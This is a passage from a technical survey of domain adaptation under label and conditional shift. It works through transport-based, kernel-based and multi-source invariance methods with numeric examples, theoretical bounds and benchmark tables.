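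Without the weights, half of the source lies at 10, but only 30% of the target lies at 12. Every plan must then move at least 20% of the total mass from class 2 to the target's class 1 cluster. Changing class proportions therefore cause the same problem for transport as for DANN. *Partial Distribution Alignment via Adaptive Optimal Transport* (2025) also warns that plans that must move all the mass tend to pair dissimilar examples, and it relaxes that requirement.

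The Wasserstein distance also reflects how far apart two distributions are. If two clusters don't overlap, their Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2 whether they are 1 or 10 units apart, while their Wasserstein distance is 1 in the first case and 10 in the second.

### Matching target clusters to source classes

In *Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift*, Rakotomamonjy, Flamary and colleagues use transport to estimate the class weights. Their Match and Reweight Strategy (MARS) works as follows:

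1. Every ten training iterations, divide the target representations into as many clusters as there are classes, by hierarchical clustering or by fitting a mixture of bell-shaped distributions. The cluster sizes estimate the class proportions but don't reveal which cluster is which class.
2. Measure the distance from the mean of each source class to the mean of each target cluster.
3. Pair classes with clusters so that the total distance is as small as possible. Each pair counts equally here, so unequal proportions can't force a class to split.
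4. Divide each cluster's share by the source share of its class to get the weights.
5. Train g and h to lower a weighted classification loss plus λ times the Wasserstein distance between P^w(Z) and Q(Z).

Step 5 is still adversarial. A network called a critic assigns a number to each representation and is trained to maximize the difference between the average number for the reweighted source and the average for the target. If the critic's output can't change faster than its input, the largest possible difference equals the Wasserstein distance.

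MARS can recover the true class weights when the moment equation fails. Suppose the scanner adds 6 instead of 2, so the target classes lie at 6 and 16. A source classifier with its boundary at 5 assigns the whole target to class 2, and the moment equation gives weights of (0, 2). MARS finds clusters of 70% and 30%. The total distance is 6 + 6 = 12 for the correct pairing and 16 + 4 = 20 for the swapped one. MARS chooses the pairing with the smaller distance and so recovers the true weights of (1.4, 0.6).

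### The condition on class positions

The pairing is correct if the classes satisfy a condition called cyclical monotonicity. Let P_j and Q_j be the distributions of Z within class j in the source and the target, and let D be the distance used for pairing. For every reordering σ of the classes, the condition requires

Σ_j D(P_j, Q_j) ≤ Σ_j D(P_j, Q_σ(j)).

The inequality must be strict for every other ordering, because a tie would let the algorithm choose the wrong pairing.

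With two classes and squared distances between class means, the condition has a simple geometric meaning. Write s₁ and s₂ for the source means and t₁ and t₂ for the target means. Expanding the squares and canceling common terms leaves

(s₁ − s₂) · (t₁ − t₂) ≥ 0.

The direction from class 2 to class 1 may therefore turn by at most 90 degrees between the domains. It doesn't turn at all if both classes move by the same vector, so the shift by 6 is harmless even though it brings target class 1 nearer to source class 2 than to source class 1.

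The condition fails if class 1 moves from 0 to 12 while class 2 stays at 10. The squared distances then sum to 144 for the correct pairing and 104 for the swapped one, so MARS swaps the classes and estimates weights of (0.6, 1.4). In Rakotomamonjy and colleagues' own failure cases, one target class also lies near a different source class, and the classes have not all moved in the same direction. *Connecting adversarial attacks and optimal transport for domain adaptation* (2022) describes a similar problem with individual examples, which transport can send to the wrong class because the closest examples across domains do not always have the same label.

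Two counterexamples from the previous section also fail this test on the raw inputs. In the number-line example, the squared distance is 8.5 for the correct pairing of class means and 8 for the swapped one. In the two-coordinate example, it is the same for both pairings.

Rakotomamonjy and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check the condition without knowing the target classes. In a two-class problem, swapping the target labels leaves the unlabeled data unchanged but reverses the sign of the product above, so exactly one of the two labelings satisfies the condition unless there is a tie. The condition rules out a full swap by assumption, and nothing in the unlabeled data supports that choice.

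### Exchanges that the condition allows

MARS also makes the stronger claim that, under the same condition and with the true weights, the classes match if the Wasserstein distance between P^w(Z) and Q(Z) is zero. The claim is false for the distance that the critic measures.

Suppose regions A and B are one unit apart, with source class 1 at A and source class 2 at B. The target has 700 examples of class 1 and 300 of class 2, and 100 of each have switched regions. The total transport distance is 1/7 + 1/3 ≈ 0.48 when the classes are paired correctly and about 1.52 when they are swapped, so the condition holds by a wide margin. Region A still contains 70% of the target, so the features match exactly under the true weights. But the source classifier misclassifies 20% of the target. The condition would keep holding until 210 examples of each class had switched regions, at which point the error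 would be 42%.

The proof uses a different distance, which treats each class distribution as a single point and measures the transport cost of moving class shares between these points. This distance is zero only if the classes match. In this example, it is 0.7 × 1/7 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.2. Computing it requires target labels, whereas the critic compares only the overall distributions of Z, which are identical.

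The clusters can also reflect an earlier mistake, because g changes between estimates. After a one-way move, for example, MARS estimates weights of (1, 1), as IWDAN does, and the features already match.

### How MARS performed

Rakotomamonjy and colleagues compared MARS with IW-WD, which combines IWDAN's weight estimates with the same Wasserstein training. They reported balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, over 20 runs. The table gives results for MARS with hierarchical clustering. The Office rows are averages over all tasks, and their shift sizes assume classes of equal size.

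| | Total variation between class proportions | No adaptation | IW-WD | MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS, largest shift | 0.53 | 78.1 | 94.1 | 89.7 |
| USPS to MNIST, largest shift | 0.53 | 78.5 | 71.5 | 77.1 |
| Visda, 12 classes, largest shift | about 0.3 | 40.6 | 46.6 | 52.1 |
| Office-31 | about 0.45 | 70.7 | 69.0 | 73.4 |
| Office-Home | about 0.67 | 47.4 | 41.5 | 47.9 |

Over all 34 tasks, MARS had the best average rank of the ten methods, at 2.95, compared with 4.16 for the unadapted network and 4.95 for IW-WD. MARS estimated the target proportions more accurately than IW-WD in 12 of 16 experiments. But on Office-Home, it beat the unadapted network by only half a point. The clustering is probably a weak spot there, since it has to find 65 classes in a 50-dimensional space.

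Clustering and pairing alone are not enough either. When Rakotomamonjy and colleagues used the paired clusters to label target examples directly, they got worse results than an unadapted network in six of seven three-class tasks.

### Moving the source representations instead

Kirchmeyer and colleagues keep the feature map g fixed and learn a second map φ that moves source representations onto target ones. Their method, Optimal Sample Transformation and Reweight (OSTAR), then trains a classifier on the moved source examples, whose labels are known. The classifier's input is φ(g(x)) for source examples and g(x) for target examples, so g itself doesn't have to satisfy GLS.

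The method looks for a map φ and class proportions π that minimize the average squared movement, summed over the source classes,

Σ_y E_P[‖φ(Z) − Z‖² | Y=y],

while making the moved and reweighted source distribution equal to the target distribution of Z. In the example with target classes at 2 and 12, adding 2 to every source representation costs 4 + 4 = 8, with π = (0.7, 0.3). Sending class 1 to 12 and class 2 to 2, with π = (0.3, 0.7), matches the target equally well but costs 144 + 64 = 208. IWDAN's domain loss is the same for both matches, whereas OSTAR's objective favors the correct one.

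Kirchmeyer and colleagues prove that the solution is unique, matches every class correctly and recovers the target proportions, under four assumptions:

- Each source class occupies its own region of the feature space.
- The least-cost φ carries each source class onto one whole target class.
- The classes satisfy cyclical monotonicity.
- The target class distributions are linearly independent.

Under the second assumption, φ can only permute whole classes. The third ensures that the correct permutation minimizes the transport objective, and the fourth then makes the proportions unique.

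The second assumption excludes one-way moves and partial exchanges, which MARS's condition allows. But it concerns the solution of the optimization problem, and it can fail even when cyclical monotonicity holds. Suppose the scanner shifts some images of class 1 much more than others, so that 400 target examples of class 1 lie at 2 and 300 at 9, while the 300 examples of class 2 lie at 12. The correct map moves part of source class 1 from 0 to 9 and has a total cost of 41. Sending all of source class 1 to 2 and dividing source class 2 between 9 and 12 has a lower cost, 6.5. OSTAR would then estimate a class 1 share of 40% and mislabel 30% of the target.

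Kirchmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that a source class might split across several target classes in practice. They expect the learned proportions to reduce the problem, but in this example the wrong proportions are part of the optimal solution. They also suggest, but do not develop, a penalty on φ that would preserve the structure of the data.

### What the transport map contributes

In practice, φ is a neural network, a critic measures the remaining mismatch, and π comes from the moment equation. The theory covers this basic version. An extended version also updates g later in training and adds information maximization (IM), which rewards confident predictions on individual target examples and an even spread of predictions over the classes.

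The table shows balanced accuracy in percent over ten runs on tasks with altered class proportions. For Visda and the Office sets, Kirchmeyer and colleagues kept 30% of the source examples in the first half of the classes, as in the IWDAN experiments. For the digits, they altered the target's class proportions. The last column shows results for Wasserstein training with the true weights.

| | IW-WD | MARS | OSTAR | OSTAR with IM | True weights |
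|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.2 | 93.8 | 88.4 | 96.7 | 96.4 |
| Visda | 50.7 | 51.9 | 49.1 | 58.8 | 55.8 |
| Office-31 | 77.3 | 80.0 | 76.2 | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| Office-Home | 54.9 | 56.2 | 54.6 | 59.5 | 58.0 |

The basic version scored below IW-WD on all four datasets, so the strong results depend on IM. IM also raised IW-WD from 50.7% to 57.6% on the cut Visda task, close to OSTAR's 58.8%. IM's reward for even predictions suits this task because the target is fairly balanced. In the shared example, it would favor predicting each class for half of the target, which would make the error at least 20%.

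On the digits, the combination does seem to matter. With the largest imbalance in the MNIST-to-USPS task, IM lowered IW-WD's accuracy from 94.6% to 91.7% but raised OSTAR's from 88.6% to 96.1%. The movement cost helped a little on the same task, where basic OSTAR scored 85.2% without it and 89.1% at the best setting. When the cost was so high that φ hardly moved anything, accuracy was 86.9%, about the same as with no adaptation.

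### Comparing classes with kernels

Luo and Ren's kernel embedding-based correction algorithm (KECA) compares source and target examples within each class directly, without a critic. It uses the same kind of squared kernel distance that JAN computes between whole domains. KECA's kernel is Gaussian, which scores two representations as similar when they lie close together. With this kernel, the distance is zero only if the class's source and target distributions are equal.

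KECA combines the classes in a measure called conditional maximum mean discrepancy. If the kernel for labels is 1 for equal classes and 0 otherwise, this amounts to adding up the squared distances for all classes. Training then goes like this:

1. Train g and h on the source alone for 40 epochs.
2. Predict the classes of the target examples.
3. Estimate the class weights with the quadratic program described earlier.
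4. Update g and h to lower the weighted classification loss plus 0.1 times the kernel distance between source classes and predicted target classes.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

Because KECA compares the domains within classes, different class proportions don't add to the distance. If the target labels were correct, a distance of zero would mean that GLS holds, with no condition on the positions of the classes. The method's theoretical support, Luo and Ren's upper bound, also concerns the true classes, and they prove nothing comparable for predicted classes.

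The two targets with identical unlabeled data show how much this matters. With true labels and a kernel that is 1 for equal values of Z and 0 otherwise, the summed distance is 0 for the target that satisfies GLS and about 0.52 for the other. If the labels instead come from a classifier that assigns every target example at a to class 1 and every one at b to class 2, the distance is 0.16 for both. The distance computed from predicted labels therefore fails to distinguish the targets, and it penalizes the one that already satisfies GLS.

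Errors in the predictions can also reinforce themselves. Suppose source classes 1 and 2 lie at 0 and 10, with the boundary at 5, and a target example of class 1 lies at 6. The classifier labels it class 2, so the kernel loss tends to pull it toward 10, making the next prediction more confident and still wrong. In the full swap, the one-way move and the even exchange, every predicted target class already matches a source class exactly, so the kernel loss is zero and can't correct the errors. KECA thus replaces the geometric condition with an assumption that the classifier is mostly right when alignment begins.

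Luo and Ren's experiments support this concern. When they skipped the 40 epochs of source training, accuracy was much lower and often declined during training. Target accuracy rose by about 10 points once alignment began after those epochs, so the predictions were good enough to help on these tasks.

### How much of KECA's lead comes from alignment

Luo and Ren tested KECA on the same cut datasets and averaged ten runs. The table shows target accuracy in percent.

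| | Total variation between class proportions | No adaptation | IWDAN | IWCDAN | KECA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 0.28 | 75.7 | 82.6 | 83.9 | 86.8 |
| Office-Home | 0.31 | 51.3 | 57.6 | 61.2 | 65.9 |
| Visda | 0.31 | 49.0 | 60.2 | 65.8 | 71.4 |

The margins over IWCDAN are 2.9 to 5.6 points, but part of them may come from the training setup. On Visda with the same 30% cut, Luo and Ren's network reached 57.7% with class weights and no alignment, well above the 49.0% in the table. Their paper also lists 59.5% for OSTAR on Office-Home, which equals the balanced accuracy that Kirchmeyer and colleagues reported for fixed, pretrained image features, so it isn't directly comparable with KECA's 65.9%.

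Comparisons within Luo and Ren's setup are more informative. They varied the share of source examples kept in half of the Visda classes. (The table's caption names Office-Home, but the text and the shift sizes point to Visda.)

| Share kept | Total variation | Weights only | Marginal alignment | Class alignment | Class alignment and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.44 | 56.8 | 55.3 | 65.4 | 66.5 |
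| 30% | 0.31 | 57.7 | 56.4 | 69.3 | 70.3 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 57.8 | 58.6 | 71.4 | 72.8 |

Aligning predicted classes improved on marginal alignment by 10 to 13 points, while the weights added only 1.0 to 1.4. The weights also raised the Office-Home result from 64.9% to 65.9%. The choice of kernel seems less important. A linear kernel, which compares only class means, reached 85.2% on Office-31, against 86.7% for the Gaussian kernel.

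### Newer methods and better proportions

Recent methods still depend on predicted labels. Ren and colleagues use a mask to block transport between different classes in domains that share only some of their classes, but the mask relies on predicted classes for the target examples. A misclassified example is therefore kept with the wrong class. *Partial Domain Adaptation via Importance Sampling-based Shift Correction* (2025) trains g to make the representation independent of the domain within each class and measures any remaining dependence by a transport cost. This also requires predicted classes when the target is unlabeled.

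*A Generalized Label Shift Perspective for Cross-Domain Gaze Estimation* (2025) applies kernel alignment to a continuous label, gaze direction. It compares all the conditional distributions at once because a continuous label has infinitely many values. According to the paper, poor early predictions may trap the model in a bad solution, so the method adds marginal alignment to make those predictions more reliable. If the marginal alignment ignores changes in the label distribution, it brings back the conflict that GLS was meant to avoid.

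Better estimates of the class proportions are still useful, even though they can't rule out an even exchange. *Disentangling Marginal Capacity from Geometry in Optimal-Transport Label Transfer* (2026) compares ways of estimating them for a method that transfers labels through a transport plan. The moment equation, its regularized version and EM recovered 4.7% to 17.8% of the gain from knowing the true proportions on single-cell data, where the measurement process had changed, and 29% to 43% on Office-Home. A first pass with nearest neighbors recovered 69% on the single-cell data, and an estimator based on transport recovered 59% on Office-Home, but no estimator was best on both. The estimates don't have to be exact, since moving 30% of the way from the source proportions to the true target proportions gave half of the possible gain. In the shared example, that would be a move from 50/50 to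 56/44.

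## Checking invariance with more labeled data

Labels from a second source domain make part of the invariance assumption testable without target labels. If the feature has the value a for 400 of 500 class 1 images from one hospital but only 340 of 500 from another, the difference is 12 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.7, so the feature is clearly not invariant between these hospitals. One can also hide the labels of one source, adapt to it as if it were the target, and score the result against the hidden labels.

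Wu and colleagues build on such comparisons to find conditionally invariant components (CICs). They use CICs to classify target data, detect when other adaptation methods fail, and keep marginal alignment from relying on features whose relation to the class has reversed.

### A feature that changes sign

A small anticausal model shows what several sources can add. Code the two classes as Y = +1 and Y = −1, equally common everywhere, and let each feature be a coefficient times Y plus independent noise with variance 1. The coefficients are:

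| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 2 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| X₃ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

X₁ is a CIC. X₂ is label-flipping because its correlation with membership in the +1 class is 0.89 in source 1 and −0.89 in the target. X₃ behaves the same in source 1 and the target but differently in source 3.

Marginal alignment can be applied to source 1 and the target with a single linear feature. Wu and colleagues call this kind of method domain invariant projection (DIP), and DANN is a related nonlinear method. The overall distribution of X₂ is the same in both domains, with one bell curve around 2 and another around −2, so X₂ passes the alignment test. Any combination of X₁ and X₃ also passes. DIP selects X₂ because it has the lowest source error of the features that pass, 2.3%, but its target error is 97.7%.

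### The conditional invariant penalty

The conditional invariant penalty (CIP) uses the labels of all the sources. For source domains P₁ to P_M, it trains g and h to minimize

average classification loss + λ × average distance between P_m(Z | Y=y) and P_m'(Z | Y=y),

where the second average runs over all classes and all pairs of sources. The distance can be a simple difference in means or the kernel distance described earlier. The target plays no part in training.

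In the example, CIP with a large λ rejects X₂ because its class means are ±2 in source 1 and ±1 in source 2. This difference in strength is enough, so CIP doesn't need data that show the sign change. It also rejects X₃, whose class means differ in source 3, and keeps X₁. The error is then 15.9% in all four domains, much lower than DIP's on the target but far from the best possible.

The number of sources CIP needs depends on how many ways the features can change. If b_m is the vector of coefficients for source m, a linear feature v·X has the same class means in all sources exactly when v·(b_m − b₁) = 0 for every m, so each additional source excludes at most one direction. Such a feature is certain to stay invariant in the target if the target's change, b_Q − b₁, is a linear combination of the source changes b_m − b₁. If ten coefficients can change independently, guaranteeing this takes at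 least eleven sources.

CIP can fail badly with too few sources. For example, a single hospital could replace sources 2 and 3, with coefficient 1 for X₂ and 0.5 for X₃. Both coefficients are 1 lower than in source 1, so X₂ − X₃ has coefficient 0.5 in both hospitals and looks invariant. CIP would combine it with X₁, which lowers the source error from 15.9% to 14.4%. But in the target, X₂ − X₃ has coefficient −3.5, and the error is 45%.

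A penalty on means does not detect a change in spread or shape. A flexible network trained on a finite sample can also make the training examples of each class match across sources without doing the same for new examples. Held-out labeled examples from every source can reveal this failure to generalize.

### Class weights that don't depend on alignment

CIP doesn't account for class proportions in the target. Wu and colleagues therefore add class weights, in a method called importance-weighted CIP (IW-CIP):

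1. Train g and h with CIP on the labeled sources.
2. Apply the classifier to the target inputs and solve the moment equation for the class weights, separately for each source because the sources can have different class proportions.
3. Train again with the weighted classification loss, keeping the penalty on differences within classes.

The order matters because the weights come from features that, unlike those in IWDAN, have never been fitted to the target. Suppose the two-valued feature from the shared example is a CIC that takes the value a for 80% of class 1 and 20% of class 2 in every domain. The moment equation then gives weights of (1.4, 0.6), however an adversarial network changes its own representation. The full swap and the one-way move are no longer stable outcomes, because they need weights of (0.6, 1.4) and (1, 1) respectively.

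Wu and colleagues prove target risk guarantees for IW-CIP that go beyond covariate shift and label shift. An elementary bound shows what such a guarantee has to contain. Let ŵ be the estimated weights for source m, let ε_m be the error of h on that source, and let ε_m^ŵ be the error after reweighting. Let δ be the largest total variation distance, over the classes, between P_m(Z | Y=y) and Q(Z | Y=y). Then

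ε_Q ≤ ε_m^ŵ + max_y |ŵ_y − w_y| ε_m + δ.

As in the earlier bounds, one term (δ) covers changes in the error rates within classes. The middle term covers mistakes in the weights.

The classifier from earlier is right for 90% of class 1 and 80% of class 2. If the estimated weights are (1.3, 0.7) instead of (1.4, 0.6), its reweighted source error is 0.135, and the weight error adds at most 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015. If Z is invariant, δ is zero and the bound is 0.15, compared with a true target error of 0.13.

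With several sources, one can estimate how much the class-conditional distributions of Z differ between sources. These differences are informative about δ only if the target differs from the sources no more than the sources differ from each other. The method has to assume this, because δ depends on target labels.

### Aligning new features together with invariant ones

In the example, CIP discards X₃ because it changes in source 3, even though it would be useful in the target. JointDIP recovers such features. It first finds CICs with CIP and holds them fixed. It then trains a new representation Z on one source while matching the joint distribution of Z and the CICs between that source and the target. An adversarial version would give the discriminator both Z and the CICs as input.

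X₂ fails this stricter test. In source 1, X₁ and X₂ tend to have the same sign, and the average of their product is 2. In the target, they tend to have opposite signs, and the average is −2. Each feature alone has the same distribution in both domains, but their joint distribution differs. X₃ passes because its relation to X₁ is the same in source 1 and the target. The table compares the methods for linear features and unlimited data. The classifier without adaptation is trained on source 1.

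| | Features used | Error in source 1 | Error in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | X₁, X₂, X₃ | 0.4% | 61.0% |
| DIP | X₂ | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| CIP | X₁ | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| JointDIP | X₁, X₃ | 3.6% | 3.6% |

JointDIP can also detect the even exchange, which known class proportions could not. In the shared example with the two-valued CIC and the true weights, 56% of the reweighted source lies in region A and has the value a. In the even exchange, region A contains 400 target examples of class 1 and 300 of class 2. If the CIC is unrelated to which examples moved, only 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 38% of the target lies in A and has the value a. A discriminator that uses both features could tell the domains apart 68% of the time, whereas one that uses only the region would do no better than chance.

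Under that condition, an exact joint match rules out every mix-up in the example. Let s be the share of the target in class 1 but in region B, and t the share in class 2 but in region A. Matching the amount in A requires s = t, and matching the amount in A with the value a requires 0.8s = 0.2t. Both hold only if s and t are zero.

A flexible g can get around this by swapping examples that have the same value of the CIC. Of the target examples at a, 560 belong to class 1 and 60 to class 2, so g can swap 60 from each class without changing the joint distribution. At b, 140 belong to class 1 and 240 to class 2, so it can swap another 140 from each. These 200 swaps produce 400 errors in 1,000 examples. The CIC has reduced the largest possible error from 60% to 40%, but a perfect joint match still doesn't guarantee a good classifier.

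The target error of h can still exceed its reweighted source error, by an amount that depends on how well the CICs predict the class. Let f be a classifier that uses only the CICs and has target error r. If the joint distributions match, h and f disagree equally often in the reweighted source and in the target, so the excess is at most 2r. In the example, r is 20%, which gives the 40% found above. If a CIC predicted the class correctly 98% of the time, the limit would be 4%.

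### Detecting failure through disagreement

CICs can also help to check a classifier that somebody else has trained. Wu and colleagues compare its predictions with those of an invariant classifier f, in a setting where the class proportions do not change. The error of f is then the same number r in the source and the target, and source labels are enough to estimate it. Write D_P and D_Q for the share of source and target inputs on which h and f disagree. For any classifier h,

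|(ε_Q − ε_P) − (D_Q − D_P)| ≤ 2r.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Where h and f disagree, at least one of them is wrong. So D_Q ≤ ε_Q + r.
2. Where h is wrong, either f is wrong too or the two disagree. So ε_Q ≤ D_Q + r.
3. Together these place ε_Q within r of D_Q. The same argument places ε_P within r of D_P, and subtracting one from the other gives the result.

Suppose h has a source error of 5%, f has an error of 4%, and they disagree on 6% of the source and 30% of the target. Disagreement is 24 points higher on the target, so the error of h is 16 to 32 points higher there, which puts its target error at 21% or more. Steps 1 and 2 alone give a narrower range for the target error, from 26% to 34%, without using the source error of h.

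When class proportions change, D_Q − r is still a lower bound if r is the error of f on the target. If f satisfies GLS, reweighting its source errors by class gives r. In the shared example, f predicts class 1 at a and class 2 at b, and it errs on 20% of each class, so r is 20% for any proportions. The following table applies the check to the earlier mix-ups, assuming that within each true class the errors of f are unrelated to those of h.

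| | True target error of h | Disagreement with f | Lower bound on error | Upper bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alignment | 0% | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| One-way move | 20% | 32% | 12% | 52% |
| Even exchange | 60% | 56% | 36% | 76% |
| Full swap | 100% | 80% | 60% | 100% |

All three mix-ups trigger an alarm, although the discriminator, the moment equation and the source accuracy revealed no problem. With 1,000 target inputs, the standard error of the disagreement rate is at most 1.6 percentage points, so sampling noise hardly matters here.

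The check is much better at finding failures than at certifying success. In the table, a lower bound of zero is compatible with an error of up to 40%. The upper bound, D_Q + r, is never below r, so the method can't certify that h is more accurate than f, even though people usually adapt h in the hope that it will be. h can disagree with f by the same amount whether it is slightly more accurate or slightly less accurate.

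The check also depends on f. If a new scanner disrupts the supposedly invariant feature, so that f errs on half of the target, a perfect h disagrees with f half the time. Someone who still believes r is 20% would conclude that h's error is at least 30%.

### Evidence from images and the assumption that remains

Wu and colleagues tested their methods on synthetic data and four image collections: MNIST, the celebrity photographs of CelebA, the tissue slides of Camelyon17, and DomainNet, which ranges from photographs to sketches. The new methods did not improve results in every case. One would expect this if the methods address a particular failure, because CICs offer little protection where no feature has flipped or where the invariant features predict the class poorly.

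The experiments also used 10% of the target labels for tuning, so they don't show how well someone without any target labels would choose λ. This choice matters particularly for CIP, because too small a penalty lets in unstable features, while too large a penalty removes useful ones whose class distributions differ slightly by chance.

Camelyon17 is the closest of these datasets to the scanner problem, since its slides come from five hospitals. If one hospital is the target, at most four can be sources. In a linear model like the one above, differences among four sources can span at most three independent directions of change, but differences in staining, scanning and patients could easily produce more.

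Adding more sources does not remove the assumption that features stable across the sources will also be stable in the target. In the example, reversing the signs of all three target coefficients, from (1, −2, 1.5) to (−1, 2, −1.5), leaves the unlabeled target data unchanged. These data therefore cannot be used to tell whether X₂ has flipped, as in the first set of coefficients, or X₁ and X₃ have, as in the second. CIP and JointDIP assume that X₂ has flipped because X₁ was stable in three hospitals. If X₁ and X₃ had flipped instead, JointDIP would misclassify 96.4% of the target data.

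Stability in three hospitals is a reason to expect stability in a fourth, and a stronger reason if the three are quite different from one another. Three hospitals with the same make of scanner offer little evidence about a new make. Ng, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* that multi-source methods often need restrictive assumptions, such as independence among the hidden variables behind the data, to identify the joint distribution in the target.

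### What twenty target labels can show

A few target labels can reveal a mix-up, even without invariant features. Suppose h is perfect on the source but misclassifies 20% of the target because of a mix-up. A random sample of 20 labeled target examples would contain no errors with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. For the even exchange, where the error is 60%, a sample of only five would contain no errors about 1% of the time.

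Ruling out small error rates takes more labels. If 20 random examples contain no error, the 95% upper confidence limit on the target error is 14%. With 60 examples it is about 5%, and with 300 about 1%. These limits hold without assumptions about Z, the class weights or the cause of the shift, provided the sample is random, which it may not be in routine practice. For example, if only patients whom the program flags receive a biopsy, the results provide no information about the cancers it missed.

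If a classifier already makes errors on the source, a few target errors don't indicate a mix-up. The earlier classifier with accuracies of 90% and 80% has a worst-class error of 20%, so under GLS its target error is at most 20%. The probability of nine or more errors in a random sample of 20 would then be at most 1%. That many errors would be good evidence against GLS, but four would be consistent with it.

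### Rare classes

Random samples are inefficient when a class is rare. In the January pneumonia outbreak, 20 random patients include one sick patient on average, and with probability 36% they include none. It's better to sample separately from each predicted class. One can then estimate the overall error as

Σ_y μ_y × (share of errors among sampled examples that h assigns to class y),

where μ_y is the share of the target that h assigns to class y. The same labels also give an estimate of the true class proportions without the moment equation. In the even exchange, a sample from region A would show that about three in seven are wrong, and every example from region B would be wrong. The estimate is 0.7 × 3/7 + 0.3 × 1 = 60%, as it should be.

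In the pneumonia example, about 70% of the patients the classifier h flags in January should be sick if its error rates are unchanged. Labeling 20 of these patients would show whether h now flags the wrong people. Missed patients are harder to find because they make up a small fraction of those h classifies as healthy. If h missed half of the sick patients instead of a tenth, only 2.6% of the unflagged patients would be sick. A random sample of 20 unflagged patients would then include no sick patients 59% of the time, and it would take about 113 labels to find at least one with 95% probability. Sampling the least confident predictions more heavily can help, provided that one corrects for the unequal sampling rates. It helps less after a mix-up, when h can make wrong predictions with high confidence.

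### Labels as evidence about GLS

A sample of target labels can refute GLS but can't establish it, because a finite sample is always compatible with some small difference within a class. Larger differences can also take many labels to detect. If h misclassifies 10% of a class in the source and 15% in the target, an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level requires about 315 labeled target examples of that class, or about 20,000 labels for 65 classes.

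A low target error does not imply that GLS holds, since the classifier h may ignore the parts of the representation that violate it. For someone who wants to use the classifier, the error rates within each class usually matter more, and they are much easier to estimate than the distribution of a representation with hundreds of dimensions.

### Using the labels to adapt

The same labels can improve the classifier. *When few labeled target data suffice* (Ha and Chen, 2025) studies linear anticausal models with real-valued labels and squared loss. It shows that when the shift affects only a few dimensions, the number of target labels needed grows with the dimension of the shift, not with the much larger dimension of the input. The source data and the unlabeled target data supply the remaining information. One of the paper's methods, FT-CIP, starts from a CIP solution and corrects it with the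 labeled target examples.

The three-feature example shows why so few labels can be enough. If only the coefficient of X₂ may have changed, Y × X₂ measures it directly for each labeled target example, with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging ten of these measurements gives about −2, with a standard error of 0.3, which leaves little doubt about the sign. Once the sign is known, a classifier can combine the flipped feature X₂ with X₁ and reach a target error of about 1.3%, compared with 3.6% for JointDIP.

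When the kind of shift is unknown, Ha and Chen suggest fine-tuning from several adapted models and using a small labeled target validation set to choose among the results. The number of extra labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. By a standard bound, 185 labels are enough to estimate one classifier's error within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, 300 are enough for ten classifiers at once, and 415 are enough for a hundred. Choosing between a correct alignment and a full swap takes far fewer, since a single label separates them if both are perfect on the source.

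Ha and Chen leave other losses, including those used for classification, to future work, and their results don't carry over directly to neural classifiers. They also observe that if the shift can be arbitrary, a few target labels are generally not enough for accurate prediction, even with unlimited source data and unlabeled target data. Checking a finished classifier is easier because the confidence limits above hold for any shift. But the limits hold only if they are computed from labels that weren't used to train or choose the classifier, so some labeled target examples have to be set aside for the final check.
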